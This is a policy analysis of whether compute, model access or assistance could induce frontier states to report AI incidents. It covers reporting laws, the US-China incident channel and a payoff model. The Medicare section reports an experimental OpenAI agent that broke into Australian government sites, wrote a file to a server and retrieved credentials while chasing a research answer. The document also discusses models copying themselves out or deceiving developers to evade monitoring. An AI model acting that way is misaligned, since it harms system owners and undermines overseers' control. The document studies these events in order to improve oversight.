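# Whether compute access and technical assistance could induce frontier AI states to report incidents

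## What counts as an AI incident, and who must report one today?

The most capable AI models come from companies in very few countries. A frontier state is one that hosts such companies, which in 2026 chiefly means the United States and China. Other countries, including rich ones such as Australia and Japan, have little direct knowledge of what happens inside those companies. A frontier state could learn that a model has escaped its developer's control, or that thieves have copied it, while no other government knows. The others would want a quick warning and have things they could offer in exchange. Whether such an offer could change what the frontier state does is an open question, and answering it requires a few definitions.

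An incident is an event in which an AI system caused serious harm or came close to it. Losing control of a model counts, as does the theft of one. A notification is a government's warning about an incident to another government or an international body. An inducement is a benefit offered in return for notification, such as access to a model or a share of compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). Assistance is outside help in investigating an incident, containing it or repairing its damage. It can also be an inducement if the state that had the incident wants the help.

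For a warning to reach other states, the company must tell its own government, which is domestic reporting, and that government must then notify the others. If a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou keeps a near-disaster to itself, Washington or Beijing has nothing to pass on, however much compute it is offered, unless it finds out another way. Its intelligence services may notice, or a victim may go public, as Hugging Face did over the July 2026 break-in five days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. A legal duty on the company to report is the dependable route, because the others rely on luck.

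### Harm, or nearly harm

The scope of a reporting duty depends on how the law defines an incident, and definitions differ most over whether harm must have occurred. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main ones. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, counts an event only if an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, also includes "near harm" events. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise include near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not.

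The wider sense of "incident", which includes events that have not yet caused harm, is the useful one for early warning. A stolen model has usually hurt nobody on the day of the theft, when other countries could still respond. Lawmakers have mostly chosen the narrower sense.

### What companies must tell their governments

The European Union's AI Act contains two reporting duties. The first, in Article 55, binds providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, and where appropriate to national authorities. A voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines in days, which the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* summarises: two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious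 cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or an infringement of fundamental rights. The Article 55 duty took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The five-day category goes further than the Act itself. It includes the exfiltration of a model's weights (its trained parameters). The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines this as access or transfer "by the model itself and/or an unauthorised actor", so it covers a model copying itself out of secure storage as well as ordinary theft. On its face, the category does not require anyone to have been harmed. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) finds that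 the Act's own definition of a serious incident does require harm, with a partial exception only for the part about fundamental rights. A developer that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that a theft with no known victims is not yet reportable.

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it to the authorities of the country where it happened. The limit drops to ten days for a death and to two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A first report may be incomplete. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could spoil a later inquiry into the causes until it has told the authorities. The article applies only to systems already on the European market, and an amendment of July 2026 postponed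 the high-risk rules. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for one large group of systems, so Article 73 will probably require few reports before then.

In the United States the duties come from individual states. California's SB 53 obliges developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds of event that qualify:

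- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm (the California State Assembly, in its analysis of the bill, puts "catastrophic" at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage);
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

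*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term identically. New York first drafted its own threshold of either 100 people dead or seriously injured or a billion dollars in damage, then replaced it with California's wording.

A Californian report also contains little detail. The statute, as CounselStack reproduces it, requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests. CalMatters (2025) reported that they go to the governor and the legislature, possibly with trade secrets blacked out. This adds a step to any American warning, because a state agency has to pass it to the federal government before the federal government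 can share it abroad. Arnold and Llerena find it odd that some state laws restrict how agencies share what they learn about companies' internal use of models, when the federal government would lead on any serious threat to national security.

China's rule is older and concerns what a model writes. An August 2023 regulation requires providers of generative AI to open channels for users' complaints and to report "illegal content" to the government. It would seem not to cover a model that broke out of a test environment without producing such content. But Wei and Heim described Chinese law as it stood in July 2025, and later rules may cover more.

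### Near misses and laboratories

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report near misses. Under Europe's Code, near-miss data appears only as background in reports on serious incidents that did happen. In civil aviation, by contrast, international rules require near misses to be investigated on a no-blame principle.

The AI industry mostly wants to keep the gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that voluntary channels are better suited to near misses and odd signals, because a broad mandatory trigger would make serious reports harder to pick out and companies warier of volunteering early signs. The Forum speaks for developers, who have an obvious interest in lighter duties, but its worry has some support from outside the industry. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting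 systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few both teach lessons and hold companies to account, because the prospect of fines deters people from giving the candid reports that the lessons depend on.

The Forum's members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) include no Chinese companies. In March 2025 they voluntarily agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. As of May 2026 they were sharing it with one another but were still exploring how to share it with governments, which are the ones that need it.

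The rules cover incidents inside a laboratory slightly better, at least on paper. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, extends the reporting duty to serious incidents caused by a model's development, as well as its use. California gives large developers a confidential way to submit summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But these summaries are forecasts, and the harm thresholds still apply to actual events. Arnold and Llerena conclude that even the July 2026 break-in, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test, arguably triggered no reporting duty under the American state laws. They object that these laws require a company to know whether an event showed deception or raised catastrophic risk before it has to report, even though the purpose of the report is to find that out.

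### Which incidents should cross a border

Not everything a government hears from its companies is worth a call to another capital. Gomez and colleagues propose a test for sorting, with eight criteria that an assessor works through in order:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Does the incident fall in an excluded domain, such as military use?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
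4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones, so that they need judging together?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it in the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containment require countries to coordinate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could recur in other systems or countries?

The three possible results are "escalate", which means that countries need to coordinate a response; "alert", which means that sharing information or lending capacity is enough; and "discard", which means that no international response is necessary. A yes to the third question leads directly to escalation, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to escalation, while a revealing near miss leads to an alert.

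The team tried the test on ten cases, most of them real and documented. They classified five as "escalate", including a cyber-espionage campaign in which a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code, two as "alert" and three as "discard". Two of the discards show how a frontier state could avoid giving warnings. An alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin was discarded at the start because nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and a government that doesn't want to report an incident can always claim that causation is unproven. The Israeli military's use of AI to pick targets was discarded because the test defers to existing military exemptions, and some of what frontier states would most like to hide will be military. The trial was small, and the people who designed the criteria also applied them, on paper. They acknowledge that other assessors might classify the same cases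 differently.

*When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) proposes escalating before harm is confirmed when three criteria are all met: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the damage. The third criterion is the most worth keeping, and stolen model weights illustrate it well. The developer knows the weights were copied but can't see what the thief does with them, while the eventual victims see an attack but don't know about the theft. Gomez and Machado warn that if the law waits until someone connects the theft to the attack, it may be too late to intervene. The precedent comes from public health, where a state must notify the World Health Organization of even a single case of smallpox.

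The Frontier Model Forum's concern about a flood of trivial reports applies less to a list this short. A stronger objection is that "loss of control" is hard to define, and a company or government can dispute that it happened. Arnold and Llerena address this by making loss of control sufficient but not necessary for a report, and by adding clearer triggers, such as a security failure or an unexpected dangerous capability.

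### From one government to the next

Once a frontier state's government knows of an AI incident, very little obliges it to tell anyone. Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that international institutions had called for AI incident reporting but that none had put it into effect. A United Nations advisory group wanted a global system. The OECD runs a monitor, but it collects media reports, so it covers only incidents that are already public. China's foreign ministry published an action plan in 2025 that supports sharing information about threats and building emergency mechanisms worldwide, but it gives little indication of how. Apart from the incident channel between the United States and China, the nearest thing to a binding rule is a paragraph in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. It requires national authorities to notify the Commission immediately of any serious incident, whether or not they have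 acted on it. The rule covers only high-risk systems and binds EU member states, not the United States or China.

Article 78(5) of the AI Act allows but does not require the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with countries outside the Union once they have a confidentiality agreement. In July 2026, Arnold and Llerena still treated the exchange of such information between the United States and its allies as something for governments to set up. No treaty appears to oblige frontier states to notify others of AI incidents.

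The decision to report therefore rests with the government, which has reasons not to. Direct evidence on governments' motives is scarce. The closest evidence is about companies, which share less information when they fear penalties, legal liability or losing a competitive edge, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Governments plausibly have similar fears.

One is blame. Notifying other countries comes close to admitting that a national company, or the officials who oversee it, failed, and victims abroad may ask for compensation. The Commission assures companies that reporting a serious incident is no admission of wrongdoing, but no regulator can give that assurance to a government that warns its neighbours. Governments may also fear retaliation. A rival might impose sanctions or ban the company's products, or respond more severely if it suspects that the accident was an attack.

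Another motive for not reporting is to protect secrets. A warning is useful to the extent that it describes the model, how it failed and how anyone noticed, but those details can expose the abilities of an unreleased system or the methods of an intelligence service. The last motive is to protect a lead over other states, which may use the news to press for a pause in development, or learn enough from the technical account to catch up. A government that announces the theft of its best model also tells every rival that there is a copy they could try to obtain.

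## How did Australia learn of an AI incident caused by an American company?

In September 2026 the Australian government learned that an American AI model had broken into one of its websites almost twelve weeks earlier. The model's developer, OpenAI, reported the break-in by emailing an inbox for tips from the public.

The model was an experimental one that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without some of the safeguards on the company's public products. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces much of the company's account. OpenAI trains and tests its models partly on research questions that they are supposed to answer from published statistics. One question asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, and the model had trouble finding the figures. It tried and failed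 to get past the access controls of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public site run by the agency Services Australia, with aggregate data from the national health insurance scheme. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in California), it got into non-public parts of the site, apparently without anyone at OpenAI or in the Australian government noticing.

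*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), published in the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, gives a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released in parliament on 23 November. After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI began searching its old training and test records for other victims, and its security team had documented the Medicare episode by 12 August. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. Staff first saw the message on Friday afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. On Monday they started testing whether the weakness was real, and they confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the Australian Cyber Security Centre heard about it that same day.

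The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

### What the agent reached

OpenAI and the government both say they have found no evidence that the agent opened anyone's medical records. ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public.

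OpenAI's first public account left out that the agent had written a file to an internal server, which the company had admitted privately two weeks earlier. The account mentioned aggregate statistics and internal file names. Albanese said that the agent had also written files to the server, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), an article on a small technology site, treated his statement as uncorroborated. But OpenAI's 10 September email to Services Australia, which Information Age quotes, had already said that the model created a small test file on the server and read it back.

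The discrepancy over credentials (such as passwords and keys) is harder to explain. The email reported no evidence that the model had accessed any, but OpenAI's statement of 28 September lists credentials among the things it retrieved. The company may have learned more in between, or it may have used the word differently in the two documents. Either way, a month of checking before the email had not produced a complete account.

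In the same statement, OpenAI named three other Australian bodies whose sites its models had used in June: the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, Victoria's health department and the Institute of Health and Welfare. In the Victorian case, OpenAI was unsure whether the data was meant to be public. *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that OpenAI judged the Institute's case too minor to disclose under its own criterion, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". OpenAI alone set the threshold for disclosure, though its judgment in this case may well have been right.

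### Where the time went

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not found the breach | 19 June to 12 August | up to 54 days |
| OpenAI knew and had not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | at least 29 days |
| Services Australia had not seen the email | 10 to 11 September | about 36 hours |
| The agency knew and the Prime Minister's office did not | 11 to 19 September | about 8 days |
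| The Prime Minister's office knew and the public did not | 19 to 24 September | about 5 days |

The longest delay occurred because OpenAI wasn't looking for the activity. No reward could have induced it to report something it didn't know about, although a standing reward might have given it a reason to search sooner. In June, the company lacked monitoring that worked while the model was running. It now says its current systems would have detected the activity and called in staff.

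Outside help with OpenAI's search of its records, including compute from the Australian government, would probably have made little difference either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 chips to review some 50 petabytes of records. The company also puts a "low double-digit percentage" of its computing power into alignment, the work of making models behave as intended.

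A reward could most plausibly have shortened the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the incident but did not disclose it, because that was the only period in which someone was deciding whether to disclose. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. If that was the reason, a very small inducement might have been enough, such as a clear promise that the Australian government would accept an incomplete first report, as Article 73 of the EU's AI Act does. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had since learned it was better to inform people even with partial information.

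Kwon's explanation may be incomplete. OpenAI had just been through the Hugging Face affair, which gave it other reasons to keep quiet about a second break-in, and Kwon, as its representative, had little reason to volunteer them. If the company feared embarrassment or legal trouble, a reward for reporting would have had to outweigh both. OpenAI did want things from Australia. According to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Canberra had refused OpenAI and its rival Anthropic an exemption from copyright law for training models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) notes that Australia also appeals to AI companies as a place for data centres. There is no public sign that anyone linked either the exemption or data centres to incident reporting.

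Australia caused most of the delays after 10 September, and no reward to an American company would have affected them. OpenAI deserves some of the blame for writing to a general inbox and, it seems, not following up with anyone senior. But Services Australia has a round-the-clock security operations centre, and still nobody opened an urgent message for a day and a half. A staffed contact point for AI companies, with a rule about whom the staff should tell next, would cost very little.

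The government's uncertainty about what had happened partly explains the last few days. Gallagher said officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The victim needed OpenAI's records to understand the break-in, so the email was useful only with OpenAI's cooperation afterwards. The released messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to.

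### Did Washington know?

No public information shows whether the US government knew about the break-in before Australia did. Albanese and Gallagher both said Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email, and press reports of their remarks mention no American warning. This is only weak evidence that there was no warning, because an ally could have sent one through intelligence channels, and a minister would be unlikely to disclose it in parliament.

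The US government may equally have had no information to share. US state laws on AI incidents probably did not require OpenAI to report this one, since nobody was hurt. But Smalley and Greig report that over the summer OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website, and copied public data from the Securities and Exchange Commission without authorisation. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents like these. If the two US agencies were among them, some US officials knew that the company's agents had been probing government sites, though not necessarily that one of the sites was Australian.

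According to the public record, OpenAI warned a foreign agency without going through its own government. That route should be quicker, but it works only when the developer can tell who the victim is. OpenAI could see from its records which server its agent had entered, but a developer whose model weights had been stolen would not know which country to warn.

The case therefore provides little evidence of how a frontier state behaves when it has bad news for its allies. OpenAI made the important decision, so an inducement offered to the US government would have gone to the wrong party.

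### Canberra chooses a legal duty

Albanese ordered an urgent review on the day he announced the breach. On 10 November his government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government has not published the full report, and that Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require companies to notify it rapidly of cyber incidents and of "misaligned behaviour", meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions. If the final bill keeps the second requirement, it could go further than the European and Californian rules, because companies would have to report misaligned behaviour even if it hurt no one. A new regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify, neglect their security duties or refuse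 independent checks of their models. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the rules would cover every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, but that the government has yet to detail the penalties. The government will also consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm. Whether the June break-in violated any existing Australian law remains unclear.

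Albanese acknowledged that the direct consequences had been minor, but said that a similar failure elsewhere might be more serious and that the law had to catch up with a fast-changing technology. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, wanted to prevent developers from using as a defence that they didn't know what their systems could do.

None of them publicly explained why they preferred a duty to a reward, and they don't appear to have considered a reward. They probably had three reasons. Offering a benefit to a company whose agent had just broken into a government server would have looked absurd. The government was also already committed to legislating. The Albanese Labor Government's *AI in Australia's interests* (2026), a press release of 15 July, had promised national AI standards eight weeks before OpenAI's email arrived. Finally, a duty requires little of Canberra, because it controls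 access to a market that the companies want.

A reporting duty's effectiveness depends on the government's chance of catching a company that ignores it, and here that chance looks poor. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had looked for similar cases involving Australian government systems and found none, but the government has no obvious way to check this. The proposed criminal offence could make matters worse by making companies more reluctant to admit incidents, a problem Wei and Heim found with fines in other industries. Independent checks of models should help somewhat, if Australia can staff them. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, complained that the plan did not say where the skilled people would come from.

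OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to work with the country on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that the company also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local response task force. The company that reported the incident thus promised benefits to the state that received the report, whereas an inducement would benefit the party that reports.

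At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would welcome a legal duty to report incidents and acknowledged that reporting was currently voluntary. The government did not set out its plan until five weeks later, so they may not support the penalties or a new criminal offence. The planned duty would apply only to companies, so if the US government learned of the next such incident first, Australian law would not require it to tell the Australian government.

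## What did the United States and China exchange for their incident channel?

In September 2026 the United States and China, its main rival, agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The public terms don't include compute, model access or assistance, so the only visible benefit to each country is receiving the other's warnings. Australia, though an American ally, does not appear to have any arrangement under which Washington would warn it of an AI incident.

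### From proposal to plan

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on the economy, in New York. Bessent told journalists afterwards that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026).

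Xinhua, China's state news agency, omitted the proposed channel from *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a short report on trade consultations that ends with one line about AI. But Bessent soon described the channel as agreed, in a CNBC interview covered by 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026), a 21 September report from the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix.

Trump played down the coming summit. He wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Late on 25 September the White House nevertheless announced a dialogue and an incident channel, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ slightly:

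| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| Status of the dialogue | the countries "established" it | the two sides agreed to establish it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but Beijing's English text kept "AI". The difference is probably cosmetic, but it could matter if an official who wanted to avoid reporting an incident argued that the model involved was not capable enough to count as super intelligence.

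In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command of them. They had agreed to establish the direct channel for serious incidents but had not yet done so. Eight days later, Al-Sayed (2026) wrote in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that Trump and Xi might discuss setting it up at their next meeting.

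That meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. It is unclear whether the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange or officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it doesn't mention the channel. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed a definition.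 None of these accounts gives further terms for the channel.

### What the terms leave open

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* went through the public statements and found no threshold for incidents, no staffing and no agreed response to an alert. An undated policy proposal, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, gives an idea of what more complete terms might look like. Comparing the two leaves at least four matters for the governments to settle:

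- Which incidents qualify? In September Bessent spoke of threats to national security, and in November of serious incidents. The proposal's triggers are much lower: death or serious harm to more than one person, losses above $200,000, or more than an hour's disruption of critical infrastructure. But all of them require harm, so they would miss stolen model weights that nobody had yet misused. Bessent's September wording could include such a theft.
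- Who sends and receives the warnings? The proposal would use existing secure contact points and coordinate through national AI institutes. Al-Sayed discusses the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a US–Soviet agreement of 1987 and operate around the clock. Australia's unread email shows why somebody has to be on duty.
- How fast must a warning come? The proposal allows 48 hours. That might be soon enough for a theft, but Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, describe cases in which either capital would have minutes. One is an AI system that interferes with a nuclear command network.
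- What happens after the warning? The proposal asks for a short summary of the failure, its impact and whether the developer has contained it, followed by a review by developers from both countries. The public terms don't require any follow-up, and they don't restrict what the recipient may do with the information.

The last gap matters most to a government deciding whether to report, because it would want to know if its own warning could become grounds for sanctions. The proposal addresses this by making reports voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. This reduces the risk of reporting without offering a reward, and would probably be easier to negotiate than a transfer of chips.

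The plan also leaves out companies, as Lim and Kok point out, although both governments depend on them to learn of incidents. OpenAI, at least, seems to welcome such channels. In the week of the September summit, it called on governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure ones, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

### What each government gained

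Each government gained a chance to hear about the other's accidents and something to announce after an alarming summer, with almost no burden on its companies. Security experts had proposed more demanding measures before the summit. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* lists a ban on AI interference with nuclear systems and a requirement for human control over serious cyberattacks, alongside a hotline. The hotline was the least demanding of the three because it doesn't stop either side from building or using anything.

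The channel also appealed to Washington because it did not look like regulation. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Beijing gained recognition. Berkowitz reads the agreement as an American acknowledgement that China is serious competition in AI.

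Either side could in principle have offered a trade concession in return for the channel. Bessent and He discussed AI and trade at the same New York meeting, and the summit produced agreements on both. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists the other agreements. The governments extended their trade truce by two months and kept working towards lower tariffs on roughly $30 billion of goods. China agreed to buy at least 10 million tonnes of American coal, and the two sides planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. None of the reported terms depends on AI warnings. There may have been a private understanding, but the channel requires so little of either side that neither should have needed to offer anything in return.

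In the months before the May summit, the United States eased some of its controls on AI chips, such as Nvidia's H200, according to *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from DigiChina, a forum hosted at Stanford University. But on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened China's access to advanced chips again, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes this as fresh friction, yet Xi still asked for more coordination on AI safety. Beijing evidently does not insist on compute in return for talking about AI, but it might still want compute, or something else, in return for disclosing an embarrassing incident.

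The closest the plan comes to sharing expertise is the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described. This exchange would be useful to both countries, but it is part of the regular dialogue. Neither government has publicly made it conditional on reporting, so a state that didn't report an incident could still take part.

### Is a warning enough in return for a warning?

A government may have good reason to warn a rival even if it gets nothing in return. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company's network. The break-in would look to Beijing like an American attack, and Washington's best chance of avoiding retaliation would be to call first and explain. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism therefore requires the two countries only to accept that they share vulnerabilities, not to trust each other.

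George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, was also positive about the New York talks, but he told the same reporters that substance would come only after the two sides had built trust. Sun and Chen may both be right about different incidents. Fear of a misunderstanding is a strong motive to report an incident that the other country will notice anyway. It gives a government much less reason to report the secret theft of a model, because the rival has seen nothing that it could misread and a warning would make it suspicious.

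Reciprocity could in theory fill this gap. A government may report a hidden incident because it hopes the other side will do the same later, and because staying quiet risks silence in return. The arrangement is stable only if each government expects to receive roughly as many warnings as it gives and can find out when the other has withheld one. Neither condition looks secure. The best-known escapes of 2026 involved an American company's agents, so Washington might expect to give more warnings than it receives, at least at first. Withheld warnings are also hard to detect, and a government can't retaliate for one it doesn't know about. Australia, for example, learned of the Medicare break-in only because OpenAI told it.

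The rivalry makes both problems worse. On 8 September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying the abilities of American models by training on their output, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which she thinks makes ambitious joint action very difficult. A warning is a more modest step, but it could still reveal something of competitive value.

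A crisis line may not work when it is needed. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington had every reason to explain itself, since the bombing was public and dangerous, but nobody in Beijing took the call. A reward for reporting would have made no difference, though rehearsals and staff with permission to answer might have helped.

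In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche cites Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of how rivals can communicate in a crisis. He worries that the United States and China lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. Manoj Harjani, a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, thinks the mechanism is easily achievable but asks whether the two governments will use it effectively.

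Some of this might improve with practice. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests cooperation could begin with sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hold it back. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) makes a similar case for regular contact before an emergency. Small exchanges would at least show each government how the other handles what it receives. But they would be poor evidence of how either would behave after a serious failure, because a government risks almost nothing by sharing harmless information.

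For now, the agreement is evidence that both governments are willing to talk about incidents. It is much weaker evidence that they would report one, particularly one that the other side would never have discovered. Reciprocity and fear of misunderstanding give governments the least reason to report these hidden incidents, so an additional reward would be needed most for them.

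## When does a reward change a state's decision to report?

A government that has found an incident nobody else knows about will report it if it expects silence to leave it worse off. How large a reward would have to be to bring that about depends on five quantities:

- R, the reward for reporting, such as a share of compute;
- S, the harm at home that outside help would avert;
- C, the cost of disclosure, which includes blame, retaliation, exposed secrets and a shrinking lead;
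- q, the probability that the incident comes out anyway;
- P, the extra cost of being caught hiding it.

A state that reports receives the reward and the help and bears the cost of disclosure, so its payoff is R + S − C. A state that stays silent loses nothing if the secret holds. If the secret gets out, the state bears C and P together, so on average silence pays −q(C + P). Reporting is the better choice when

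R + S − C > −q(C + P),

which rearranges to

R + S + qP > (1 − q)C.

The right-hand side is the state's loss from disclosure, reduced by the chance that it would have suffered that loss anyway. The rule does not include harm to other countries, which matters only if the government cares about foreigners or if they can penalize it.

The numbers in this table are invented, and their units are arbitrary:

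| State | C | q | P | R + S must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor state | 10 | 0.3 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Frontier state | 50 | 0.3 | 5 | 33.5 |
| Frontier state, heavier penalty | 50 | 0.3 | 40 | 23 |
| Frontier state, likelier exposure | 50 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Frontier state, both changes | 50 | 0.9 | 40 | −31 |

The frontier state needs about six times as large a reward as the poor state because it has more to lose by disclosing. With both changes, it would report without a reward, even if its loss from reporting were up to 31 greater. Most of this effect comes from the higher chance of exposure. Each rise of ten percentage points in q lowers the reward the frontier state needs by a tenth of C + P, or 5.5 when P is 5. Adding 10 to the penalty lowers it by only 3 when q is 0.3, because the state expects a 70% chance of escaping the penalty.

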